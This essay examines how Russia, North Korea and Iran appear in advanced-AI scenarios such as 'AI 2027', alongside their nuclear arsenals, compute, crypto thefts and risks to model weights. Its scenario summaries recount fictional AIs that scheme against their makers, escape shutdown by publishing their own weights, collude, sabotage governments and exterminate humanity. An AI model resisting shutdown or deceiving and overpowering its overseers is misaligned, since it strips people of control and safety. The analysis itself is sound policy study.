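# Russia, North Korea and Iran in Scenarios of Advanced AI

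## Spoiler states and the nuclear and AI strength of Russia, North Korea and Iran

Scenarios of advanced AI are dated, step-by-step stories about how the technology could develop over the next few years and who would end up in control of it. Most published scenarios are about the United States and China, because companies in these two countries build nearly all frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), with the Chinese some months behind the Americans. Russia, North Korea and Iran build no frontier AI, but Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, Iran has missiles and drones, and hackers work for all three governments. Such a state has no chance of winning the AI race but might seriously disrupt it. It might also matter very little, which is what planners assume when they leave it out.

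### What a spoiler is

The term "spoiler" comes from the study of civil wars. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, Stedman (2000; first version 1997) asked why some peace settlements collapse. He described spoilers as leaders and parties who expect a coming peace to harm their power, interests or beliefs, and who turn to violence to stop it. In Angola, for example, about 300,000 people died in the war that resumed after the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi refused to accept the result of the 1992 election.

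Stedman sorted spoilers mainly by what they want. A limited spoiler has a bounded aim, such as redress for a grievance, a share of power or basic security for its followers. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not change its mind. A greedy spoiler falls between the two, and its aims grow when risks and costs are low and shrink when they are high. Mediators can bring a limited spoiler into a settlement by meeting its demand, and a greedy one if they also stop it from asking for more, but they have to defeat or sideline a total spoiler. Stedman added that a party with limited goals may still sacrifice a great deal for one small, fixed demand, which matters when that party has nuclear weapons.

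Stedman's idea of a spoiler only partly fits a technology race. For him, spoilers exist only once there is a peace process to undermine, after at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact. An AI race has no pact, but an outsider could wreck a competitor's lead or the supply of chips and electricity behind it. In this looser sense, a spoiler state is one that cannot win a contest or shape a settlement but can delay, damage or wreck it. If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down, Stedman's original definition would apply, and a state left out of the deal would be what he called an outside spoiler. In civil wars, outside spoilers tended to attack openly, while parties that had signed cheated by stealth.

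Stedman's remedies for spoilers were inducement (giving the spoiler what it wants), socialization (holding it to agreed norms, with rewards and punishments) and coercion. All three need a custodian, usually the United Nations in the 1990s, whose job is to make the peace hold. An AI race has no custodian, and China might be quite content to see Russia slow the Americans down. The intent to spoil may also be absent. A data centre could burn in a war over something else, and its owner would lose the same chips as in an attack meant to slow its AI work.

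The warning that pressure on one spoiler can embolden another still applies here. In Rwanda, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers to press President Habyarimana to carry out the agreement he had signed. The pressure worked on him, but it also emboldened the extremists outside the agreement, who went on to commit genocide. Measures against North Korea or Iran could misfire in a similar way if planners don't consider how Russia might respond.

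Calling a state a spoiler also assumes that what it spoils is worth having. That is a reasonable assumption about peace in Rwanda, but much less obvious for an American lead in AI. From Moscow's perspective, the United States is the one upsetting a stable balance. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues write in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) that Russia's leaders have long been convinced that US missile defences endanger Russia's ability to retaliate. The planned Golden Dome system is unlikely to reassure them. Its estimated cost is $1.2 trillion, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). And when New START, the treaty that capped both countries' deployed long-range warheads, expired in February 2026, Washington turned down a Russian offer to keep observing its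 limits. However, Russia had itself stopped sharing its data under the treaty before Putin suspended Russian participation in 2023.

### Warheads, and Iran's lack of them

A nuclear state most wants its arsenal to provide second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. This depends less on how many warheads the state has than on how many would survive an attack. Russia is well placed in this respect. *Current status*, an estimate for January 2026 from the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project, lists 13 operational missile submarines with 208 missiles, and 198 missiles on road-mobile launchers. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of these submarines and launchers at about the same time.

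Kristensen and colleagues estimated that in March 2026 Russia had about 4,400 warheads for use by its forces. Of these, about 1,796 were long-range warheads deployed on missiles or at bomber bases, about 810 were long-range warheads in storage, and about 1,794 were for shorter-range weapons. Another 1,020 or so were retired and waiting for dismantlement, for a total inventory of roughly 5,420. In the same month, the head of US Strategic Command put the number of usable warheads at about 4,600. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, thought the true number was probably somewhat lower, perhaps closer to 4,400, but they led both counts, so the two estimates are not independent. They have less information to work with now that the treaty's data exchange has ended.

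Parts of this arsenal have problems. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years late, and its flight in May 2026 was its first known success since April 2022. Russian weapons have also performed worse in Ukraine than experts expected, and Kristensen and colleagues think similar faults may affect the nuclear forces. This offers planners in Washington little reassurance, because about 900 deployed warheads would still work even if half failed.

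An arsenal like that can be useful without being fired. Nuclear brinkmanship means deliberately raising the risk of nuclear war to make an opponent give way. When it works, it is because the opponent cannot be sure how much of the threat is a bluff. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia's nuclear signals during the war in Ukraine seem to have been meant mainly to keep the United States and NATO from intervening militarily.

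North Korea's force is far smaller than Russia's and harder to count. Kristensen and Korda estimated that by January 2026 it had probably assembled around 60 warheads and had enough fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that explode, for at least 90. It is producing more, and in 2025 it showed a new solid-fuelled intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-20. North Korea has much less margin for losses with 60 warheads than Russia has with 4,400, so it has more reason to worry about a surprise attack that disarms it.

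Nobody has shown that Iran has nuclear weapons, and Kristensen and Korda do not include it in their count of nine nuclear-armed states. Iran did have a large capacity to enrich uranium, which produces reactor fuel or, if taken further, bomb material. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants over twelve days in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to be working. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that it brought further strikes on nuclear facilities.

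The bombing also left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear activities. Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, into the bombed sites since June 2025. In the quarter before its November 2026 board meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Its last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, was 440.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish how much there is now, what form it is in, or where it is.

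Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. It declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day and they have never seen it. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A scenario set in late 2026 should therefore treat Iran as a state without a bomb, while allowing that its route to one may be shorter than its three wrecked plants would suggest. For now, Iran cannot make a nuclear threat, so it would have to affect an AI race by other means.

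### Chips and models

Compute is the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A country can therefore use good AI without being able to make it, and much of the confusion about Russia's position comes from mixing up using AI with making it.

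Russia, North Korea and Iran have very little of the computing power used for frontier AI. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, uses data from the research group Epoch AI and gives the United States about 75 percent of this computing power, China 15 percent, the European Union under 5 percent and all other countries together 5 percent. The chart does not list the three states separately. They share the last 5 percent with Japan, Britain, India, the Gulf states and every other remaining country, so their combined share is well below 5 percent.

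The country shares are rough. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimate that *GPU Clusters*, Epoch's inventory of large installations, covers only 10–20 percent of the world total, and it could easily miss a secret military cluster. But the shares are consistent with Epoch AI's finding, based on chip ownership, that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Training is even more concentrated. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch's records of notable models, found in August 2026 that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

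Russian sources rate Russia somewhat higher. Kirill Chernovol, an analyst in Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol* (2026), called it a "secondary AI power", level with Singapore and Japan in the number of AI clusters that national cloud providers run. That count doesn't include the clusters' size, though, and Chernovol also expects the American and Chinese duopoly to last. In a survey of Russian companies cited in bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026), the most common AI chip was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card far less powerful than the chips frontier laboratories train on. Russian use of rented AI chips rose 507 percent in a year, but most of that is companies using AI for customer support or fraud detection, on foreign hardware that reaches them despite sanctions.

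Russia's best domestic model is probably GigaChat 4, which the state-controlled bank Sberbank presented on 26 November 2026. The bank says in CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026) that the model plans a task, carries it out, checks the result and corrects its own mistakes, working in the background for several hours, and that developers may download it under a permissive licence. Experts put the cost of developing the bank's new model at 4–6 billion roubles, roughly $50–75 million, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). Such autonomous work is an advance for a Russian model, though the bank acknowledged in its announcement that the world's leading models could already do it.

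Dmitry Solntsev, who heads Sberbank's Siberian division, said in October 2026 that GigaChat trailed the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by about a month, down from a year at the start, according to Vek's *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка* (2026). The bank's own earlier comparison makes this hard to believe. Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra Publicly Released*, which announced its previous flagship in July, described the finished assistant as only "comparable" to DeepSeek V3.2, a model from late 2025. That put GigaChat more than half a year behind DeepSeek, which was itself behind the American companies. The same announcement has some better results, including a 68.7 percent win rate against OpenAI's GPT-5, but the judge was another AI model and GPT-5 was by then about a year old. Solntsev could still be right if Sberbank closed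 most of the gap in three months, but it would take an independent test to settle the question, since he works for the company that sells GigaChat.

Outside observers judge Russia's AI more harshly. Almost all of the country's major AI systems rest on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames institutions rather than a lack of talent, arguing that founders take their companies abroad because neither courts nor political competition protect what they build at home. Kiselev sees the same pattern in Iran, where sanctions in the 2010s led to local versions of Amazon and Uber, which members of the elite later seized. This explanation fits both countries, but China is a counterexample to the general claim that concentrated power leads to technological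 stagnation.

Neither Iran nor North Korea has a model known to be anywhere near the frontier.

| State | Nuclear warheads | Best domestic AI model | Share of world compute | Main means of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 4,400 usable; about 5,420 with retired ones | GigaChat 4 (November 2026) | No separate figure; within the 5% for "other" countries | Nuclear threats, sabotage, hacking, propaganda |
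| North Korea | Around 60, with material for at least 90 in all | None known near the frontier | No separate figure; within the same 5% | Theft by hackers, nuclear and missile threats |
| Iran | None shown; enriched uranium unaccounted for | None known near the frontier | No separate figure; within the same 5% | Missiles, drones, hacking |

Hardly anything in the last column requires frontier AI. A state can cut a cable, fire a missile or steal a file with tools it already has. Propaganda is a partial exception, because AI makes text and video cheap to produce. World Finance's *Russia’s other AI war* describes Russia as lagging in chips and models and putting its effort into polluting the information environment instead.

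### What Russian officials say about the gap

Officials in Moscow describe Russia as a contender in AI. In November 2025 Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, compared AI to the nuclear club, saying that only countries able to build their own large language models would have real influence in this century and that Russia was one of the few. But Modern Diplomacy's *Russia Says AI Will Create a New ‘Nuclear Club’ of Global Powers* noted that Russia also admitted it could not match the leaders in computing power or scale. The comparison also overstates Russia's strength, because a country can deter a much stronger one with a few dozen warheads but cannot deter anyone with a model half a year out of date.

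By July 2026 the Kremlin was openly saying that Russia lagged behind the United States. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, told a youth forum that Russia was still among the five countries in the race and that he hoped it would narrow the gap by "inhuman efforts", according to Lenta.ru's *В Кремле пообещали сократить отставание от США в одной сфере* (2026).

In a speech on 26 November 2026, at the same Sberbank conference that introduced GigaChat 4, Putin said he wanted AI to spread through the whole economy and argued that owning the latest generation of it does not guarantee technological superiority. The state outlet Sputnik quoted him in *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). He said the most advanced models cost more and more and might never pay for themselves. He still wanted Russia to have its own foundation models, the large general models on which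 others build, as a defence against a situation in which someone "presses a button" and everything stops working.

A leader who cannot afford frontier AI has a reason to call it overrated, so these statements don't prove what Moscow wants. Taken at face value, though, they fit Stedman's limited spoiler, because Russia is asking not to be shut out of the technology or cut off from it, and a rival could in principle grant that. A greedy spoiler would say the same things for as long as it thought disruption would do it more harm than good.

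## What "AI 2027" and other scenarios say about Russia, North Korea and Iran

*AI 2027* (2025) is probably the best-known scenario of advanced AI. It is by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit. The story runs from mid-2025 to 2030, with long notes and appendices on matters such as chip supply and how countries could verify a treaty. Russia appears in it four times, and North Korea and Iran do not appear.

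"AI 2027" follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to help build the next, so progress keeps speeding up. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against its makers. A whistleblower goes to the press in October, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. The American and Chinese AIs later make a secret deal with each other and wipe out humanity in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. OpenBrain then builds an AI that does what it is told, and the story ends with a world government under American control.

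### Russia's four appearances

In "AI 2027", Chinese spies steal the weights of an earlier model, Agent-2, in February 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in an appendix that Russia also tries to steal the weights but fails, because it waited too long and had not infiltrated the right places. Russian spies do regularly steal algorithmic secrets (the methods behind the models), but these are of little use to a country with no serious AI project of its own. This matches Russia's real position in 2026, behind the American and Chinese companies.

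Russia appears again in October 2027, when the leak about Agent-4 sets off a public backlash. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, which have been trying for years to turn Americans against AI, add to it. Of Russia's actions in the story, this is the most likely to affect the outcome, because public pressure is one of the committee's two reasons for slowing down, and two members changing sides would be enough to switch the ending. But "AI 2027" does not estimate how much the bots contribute, and Americans in the story are already suspicious of AI without them.

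In the same month, European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause. Russia joins in, along with India, Israel and China. This is ordinary diplomacy, and many American voters in the story also want a pause, so it is hard to call it spoiling. Nothing more comes of the summits in either ending.

Russia's last appearance in "AI 2027" is in February 2028, and only in the slowdown ending. The US President has just rejected a compromise with China and chosen to race for outright victory. Russia, "lagging far behind in AI", voices resentment and hints at "strategic countermeasures". In Russian military usage "strategic" often refers to long-range nuclear forces, so this could be a nuclear threat, but it could just as well mean sabotage. The story never returns to it. In the same paragraph, the Middle East, Africa and South America watch uneasily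 as they become irrelevant, which is the closest the story comes to mentioning Iran.

### Nuclear deterrence without Russia

"AI 2027" discusses nuclear weapons. In August 2027, American defence officials ask what would happen if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, and diplomats wonder whether America and China could then avoid a nuclear war. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's AI warns the President that China might start a war, possibly a nuclear one, if it saw that it was about to lose permanently. In the race ending, the AI offers the US military a few thousand undersea drones that would follow enemy nuclear submarines and attack them all at once, so that the enemy would lose its second-strike capability.

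China is the opponent in all of these passages. Russia's arsenal is several times larger than China's, but no American official in the story asks what Russia might do with it.

This is odd, because Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", has used Russia to explain why the run-up to superintelligence could be unstable. His *My Takeaways From AI 2027* imagines an America that is about to get nuclear weapons and a Russia that has none. Russia would have to surrender or try "some desperate gambit" to destroy the American programme. The real Russia is in a stronger position because it already has nuclear weapons. It could use them to threaten the American AI programme without attempting a raid, although the threat would work only if Washington believed it.

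If Russia had followed its hint of February 2028 with an open nuclear threat, the President would have had another reason to make a deal with China, which his AI adviser had listed as one of three options. America and China reach a deal in July 2028 anyway. A Russian threat might have brought the deal forward by a few months, or the President might have ignored the threat as he ignored China's vaguer ones. Neither outcome would have put Russia in the lead, but a crisis between three nuclear powers could go wrong in more ways than a crisis between two.

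The July deal would do little to restrain Russia. America and China agree to replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the deal. Once most of the chips in both countries run this AI, a government that wanted to break the deal would first have to fight the AI running on much of its own infrastructure. That could restrain countries whose military power depends on AI, but Russia has few AI chips and can launch its missiles without them.

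By 2030 in "AI 2027", pro-democracy protests break out in China, the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup follows. "Similar events play out in other countries", which then join a world government with United Nations branding and "obvious US control". "AI 2027" does not say whether Russia is one of these countries, and it is hard to see how the Chinese method would work there. China's government falls because it gave DeepCent's AI a central place in its military and administration, and that AI had secretly betrayed it. For Russia's government to fall in the same way, it would have to depend just as heavily on a foreign AI, or the American AI would have to break into Russian systems from outside. Putin wants Russia to have its own models partly to avoid such dependence.

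*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also criticized the slowdown ending for its "wildly optimistic miracles", while granting that it was not meant to be realistic. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves call the ending's assumptions about controlling AI optimistic. It would take another miracle for Russia to join an American-led world government without a fight, whether or not the AI obeyed.

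Russia's absence is less of a problem for the race ending. Agent-5, the successor to Agent-4, moves cautiously because humans still have nuclear weapons and might be able to stop it for good. But "AI 2027" says December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of staying in control. A government that learned about Agent-4 from the October leak would have had about two months to act. After that, nothing Moscow does makes much difference. The AI releases biological weapons in major cities in 2030, and drones kill the few survivors, including sailors on submarines.

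### The same count in other scenarios

*AI 2027* could be an exception, so this section makes the same count in other scenarios. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation on the same story in which several American companies are nearly level in the AI race, and Agent-4 escapes when it expects OpenBrain to shut it down. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, describes eight possible futures. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

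The table gives the number of paragraphs that name each state, its government or its people. The counts include notes and appendices but exclude summaries that retell the story. For the RAND report, they cover the text from the introduction to the end of the fifth scenario.

| Scenario | Russia | North Korea | Iran | Role of these states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues (*AI 2027*) | 4 | 0 | 0 | Russia fails to steal a model, spreads propaganda, joins calls for a pause and hints at countermeasures |
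| AI Futures Project (competing AIs) | 2 | 0 | 4 | Russia and Iran use the escaped AI; Iran attacks a data centre; Russia warns of a nuclear response |
| Pavel and colleagues (scenarios 1–5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Restrictions on chips and other inputs hold Russia back |

North Korea is missing from all three texts, which is striking because it has nuclear weapons and government hackers. However, three texts are a small sample, and two of them come from the same group.

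In *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary. In the later competing-AIs scenario, Agent-4 does this on a large scale. It publishes its own weights in November 2027 and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, telling them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. Washington threatens sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4 and offers a share of American compute to countries that let US inspectors into their large data centres. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the inspections and begin to use Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks.

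In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates on 4 December. Iran calls the attack a defensive act to slow American AI and promises worse until the United States stops. Russia and China warn that more AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure, but by the end of the month it has signed a treaty that switches off roughly 90 percent of the world's AI compute for several months. That would be a remarkable success for a state with no chance of winning the AI race. Drones were also a good guess for the weapon, since Iran attacked Amazon data centres in March 2026, a few months after the scenario was written.

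The threats succeed because the American AI, Elara-3, advises the White House to make a deal. It says the White House could normally dismiss such threats, but Agent-4 and its Chinese ally are influencing many of the decisions and, unlike human leaders, do not fear retaliation. According to a note in the scenario, however, neither AI has managed to get into any country's nuclear command system. Humans in Moscow and Beijing would therefore still decide whether to launch, and they have as much reason to fear retaliation as before. Elara-3's advice may still be right, since the two AIs have conventional and biological weapons, but its reasoning is a weak argument for taking the Russian nuclear threat at face value.

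Russia then drops out of the story. The treaty's signatories are the United States, China and a handful of other countries with enough compute to upset a pause. Russia's warheads helped to force the deal, but Russia may not be a signatory because it has only a tiny share of the world's chips. In later decades authoritarian governments fall and countries again join a US-led world government, but the scenario does not say what happened to the Russian arsenal.

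When the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, commented that the upheaval followed by a grand treaty seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in his group's war games. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war.

The RAND report contains less about Russia, which it mentions only once. In its first scenario, America and its allies restrict access to chips and other inputs, which hampers China, Russia and others. In the third, AGI is cheap and spreads everywhere, and hostile states are among the many possible sources of trouble. Russia, North Korea and Iran would all fit that description, but Pavel and colleagues name none of them.

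Their fifth scenario, "The New '90s", is more useful because it states its assumption that America's adversaries are too weak to challenge its leadership. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* needs much the same assumption but does not state it. The comparison with the 1990s is also a good one, because the United States dominated world politics in that decade while Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads. So American leadership does not require Russia to disarm or submit, though a world government under American control probably would.

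Researchers also sort possible futures in ways that make these states easy to miss. Pavel and colleagues sort theirs by how many actors develop AGI and by whether it strengthens America, its adversaries or neither. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sorts five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated development is. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is about competition between the United States and China. None of these schemes has an obvious place for a country that develops no advanced AI but could damage countries that do.

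### Why these states are missing

The explanation Kokotajlo and colleagues come closest to giving is a lack of compute. They describe Russia as far behind and the secrets it has stolen as nearly useless without an AI project. In August 2027 of their scenario, American companies hold 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China 10 percent, which leaves 20 percent for everyone else, including America's allies. This explains why Russia builds no rival to Agent-4, but not why the scenario doesn't mention Russian warheads, since a nuclear threat takes no compute.

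A scenario also has to be simple enough to write. There is direct evidence that this shaped the competing-AIs scenario, which kept the timeline of *AI 2027* because changing too much at once would muddy the analysis. Although its author also thought it plausible that the treaty would break down and lead to a world war, he chose the version in which it holds, largely because it was "more tractable to model". That was a sensible way to finish the story, but Russia and Iran would probably have mattered most in the war version, which he did not write.

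The same explanation may apply to *AI 2027*, but this is only an inference. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted the story to be concrete at every step, and they scrapped and rewrote it many times. Each extra country would have required them to invent more decisions, but they do not give this as a reason for leaving any country out.

Expertise may also matter. Pavel and colleagues conducted 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts, and warn that their scenarios may reflect those experts' technical focus and blind spots. They do not name Russia or any other actor as a blind spot. *AI 2027* has no comparable warning. It mentions expert interviews and its team's strong forecasting record, especially on AI, so it is a guess that the team lacked nuclear expertise.

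Specialists in nuclear weapons give leading roles to North Korea and Russia, which *AI 2027* barely mentions or leaves out. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton wrote a set of crises for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as part of a 2024 study. The crises take place in 2029, a year that *AI 2027* also covers, and the United States faces China, North Korea or Russia. Iran, which has no bomb, is not one of the adversaries.

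AI scenarios that leave out these states should not be counted as independent judgments, because the people who write them talk to one another. The Centre for Future Generations gathered feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, and joined a study group whose members criticise each other's scenarios. Pavel and colleagues cite *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" as earlier examples of detailed scenarios. It is a fairly safe inference, though not a documented fact, that these links spread a habit of writing only about America and China.

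*SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that people mostly take the scenario as a warning about competition with China, and much less as a warning about unsafe AI. It cites an interview in which Vice President JD Vance indicated that he had read *AI 2027*. This reception came after publication, so it cannot explain the scenario's content, but it could encourage later authors who want attention in Washington to write about China again.

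The omission may also be correct. A forecaster who describes one likely future has to leave out most of what could happen. In the race ending, AI goes from matching the best human programmers to superintelligence in nine months, from March to December 2027. A foreign government would have only those nine months to notice this, understand it and agree on a response. If superintelligence could then find and destroy Russia's weapons before they were launched, its objections would hardly matter, but whether it could do so is a separate technical question.

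This defence is weaker for the RAND report. Pavel and colleagues quote the strategist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable. They chose their scenarios for impact rather than probability and set out to include unlikely events with extreme consequences. A Russian nuclear ultimatum over AI is such an event, but their first five scenarios contain nothing like it.

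Even in *AI 2027*, the defence depends on how fast the leader pulls away. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions the assumption that the leading AI would rapidly gain "godlike economic and destructive powers", and adds that his arguments become stronger if AI takes longer to arrive. The AI Futures Project says that when it wrote *AI 2027*, 2027 was its most likely year rather than its median forecast, and that much the same events could happen in 2030 or 2035. It thinks the speed of progress once AI takes off matters more than the date. That may be true for the contest between the companies, but a later start would give Russia more time to prepare and North Korea more time to build warheads.

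The slowdown ending gives outsiders more than two years between the October leak and the world government of 2030. In July 2026 the group proposed a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under that plan Russia, North Korea and Iran would have well over a decade to bargain, steal or attack, and anyone writing a scenario about it would have to explain why those countries did none of these things.

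## North Korea's thefts and the theft of AI models

AI scenarios tend to leave out North Korea, but its hackers have repeatedly broken into technology companies that had strong incentives to secure their systems. So far they have mostly stolen money. Model weights would be the most valuable thing to steal from an AI company, because a thief with a copy would have the finished model without paying for the research and training.

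### Billions in cryptocurrency

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI quickly blamed North Korea, and the theft made up roughly 40 percent of all the cryptocurrency that hackers stole worldwide that year, according to Fortune (2025). Gerut (2026) reported in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* that North Korea's total for 2025 was a record $2 billion. The US State Department put the total at more than $2 billion, including $400 million in the last few months of the year, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

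A much larger theft followed on about 29 October 2026, when hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, the FBI again blamed North Korea, and Binance said the hackers may have got in through a software engineer's laptop. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* traced the transfers and found that most of the money left within about 20 minutes.

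Some digital currencies have an issuer that can freeze them, and within a day or so issuers and others had frozen nearly $2.7 billion of the stolen money. By 23 November the US government had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Roughly $3.4 billion remained out of reach, and Greig (2026) reported in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* that the hackers were still laundering money in mid-November.

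TRM Labs estimates that North Korea has stolen $12.8 billion in 100 incidents since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. Its share of the value of all cryptocurrency hacks rose from 7 percent in 2020 to 85 percent in 2026. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of the total. Without the Binance theft, the figure for 2026 would be about $1 billion, half the total for 2025, so these figures do not show steady growth in skill.

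The other thefts of 2026 were still large by ordinary standards. Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026) reported one of them in September. In November the Justice Department (2026) seized online infrastructure behind a scheme called FaceStealer, which used AI and people's trust in video calls to steal more than $400 million in 18 months. FaceStealer also targeted people who work on open-source software. AI laboratories rely heavily on such software, so a campaign like this could reach them even if its operators only wanted money.

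Most of these attributions come from the US government or from companies that sell tracing services, and neither source publishes all its evidence. For the Binance theft, however, the victim named the same North Korean group as the FBI.

### Remote workers

North Korea also earns money by placing its citizens in foreign companies. They get remote technology jobs under false identities, and the government spends the proceeds on its nuclear programme, according to NDTV's *North Korea Has Stolen Billions In Crypto, Tech Firm Salaries*. This account draws on an October 2025 report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which the United States and ten allies set up to watch how North Korea evades UN sanctions. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) called the report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber activities.

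The Monitoring Team treats theft, fraudulent employment and espionage as parts of one system. A joint statement from its members, published on the website of the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, links all three to North Korean organisations already under UN sanctions. North Koreans have combined these methods at cryptocurrency companies, using AI to appear to be working from countries such as the United States. They gained access to privileged information and then caused large breaches, Fortune reported.

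For an AI laboratory, this is probably the most worrying part of the record, because an employee is already inside many of the company's defences. Most employees don't have access to the weights, though. A contractor who maintains a website would need further access, and each attempt to get it would give the laboratory a chance to detect them.

Money seems to be the main reason North Korea has focused on targets other than AI models. NDTV notes that, unlike China and Russia, North Korea has used much of its hacking capability to fund its government. Gerut named financial firms as the next targets. For now, the thefts affect an AI race mainly by paying for the warheads and missiles that might later give North Korea influence over it.

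### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies do so.

The closest real case is a form of copying called distillation. The copier asks a model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA said that six Chinese companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The copier also tries to learn how the model reasons (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026).

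Distillation produces an imitation of a model, not the original weights, and the copier needs enough chips to train the imitation. That suits a Chinese company much better than North Korea. But many Chinese developers publish their weights, so North Korea could still get some of the copied abilities for free.

The lack of a confirmed theft of an AI model is only weak evidence that none has happened. When hackers empty a cryptocurrency wallet, the transfer appears on a public ledger and the owner soon notices that the money is gone. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the laboratory might never find out. If it did, it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

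### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five levels of protection, each defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a laboratory at that level could probably stop. To make the levels comparable, the report gives a rough team size, length of time and budget for each kind of attack.

| Level | Attacker the laboratory can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
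|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

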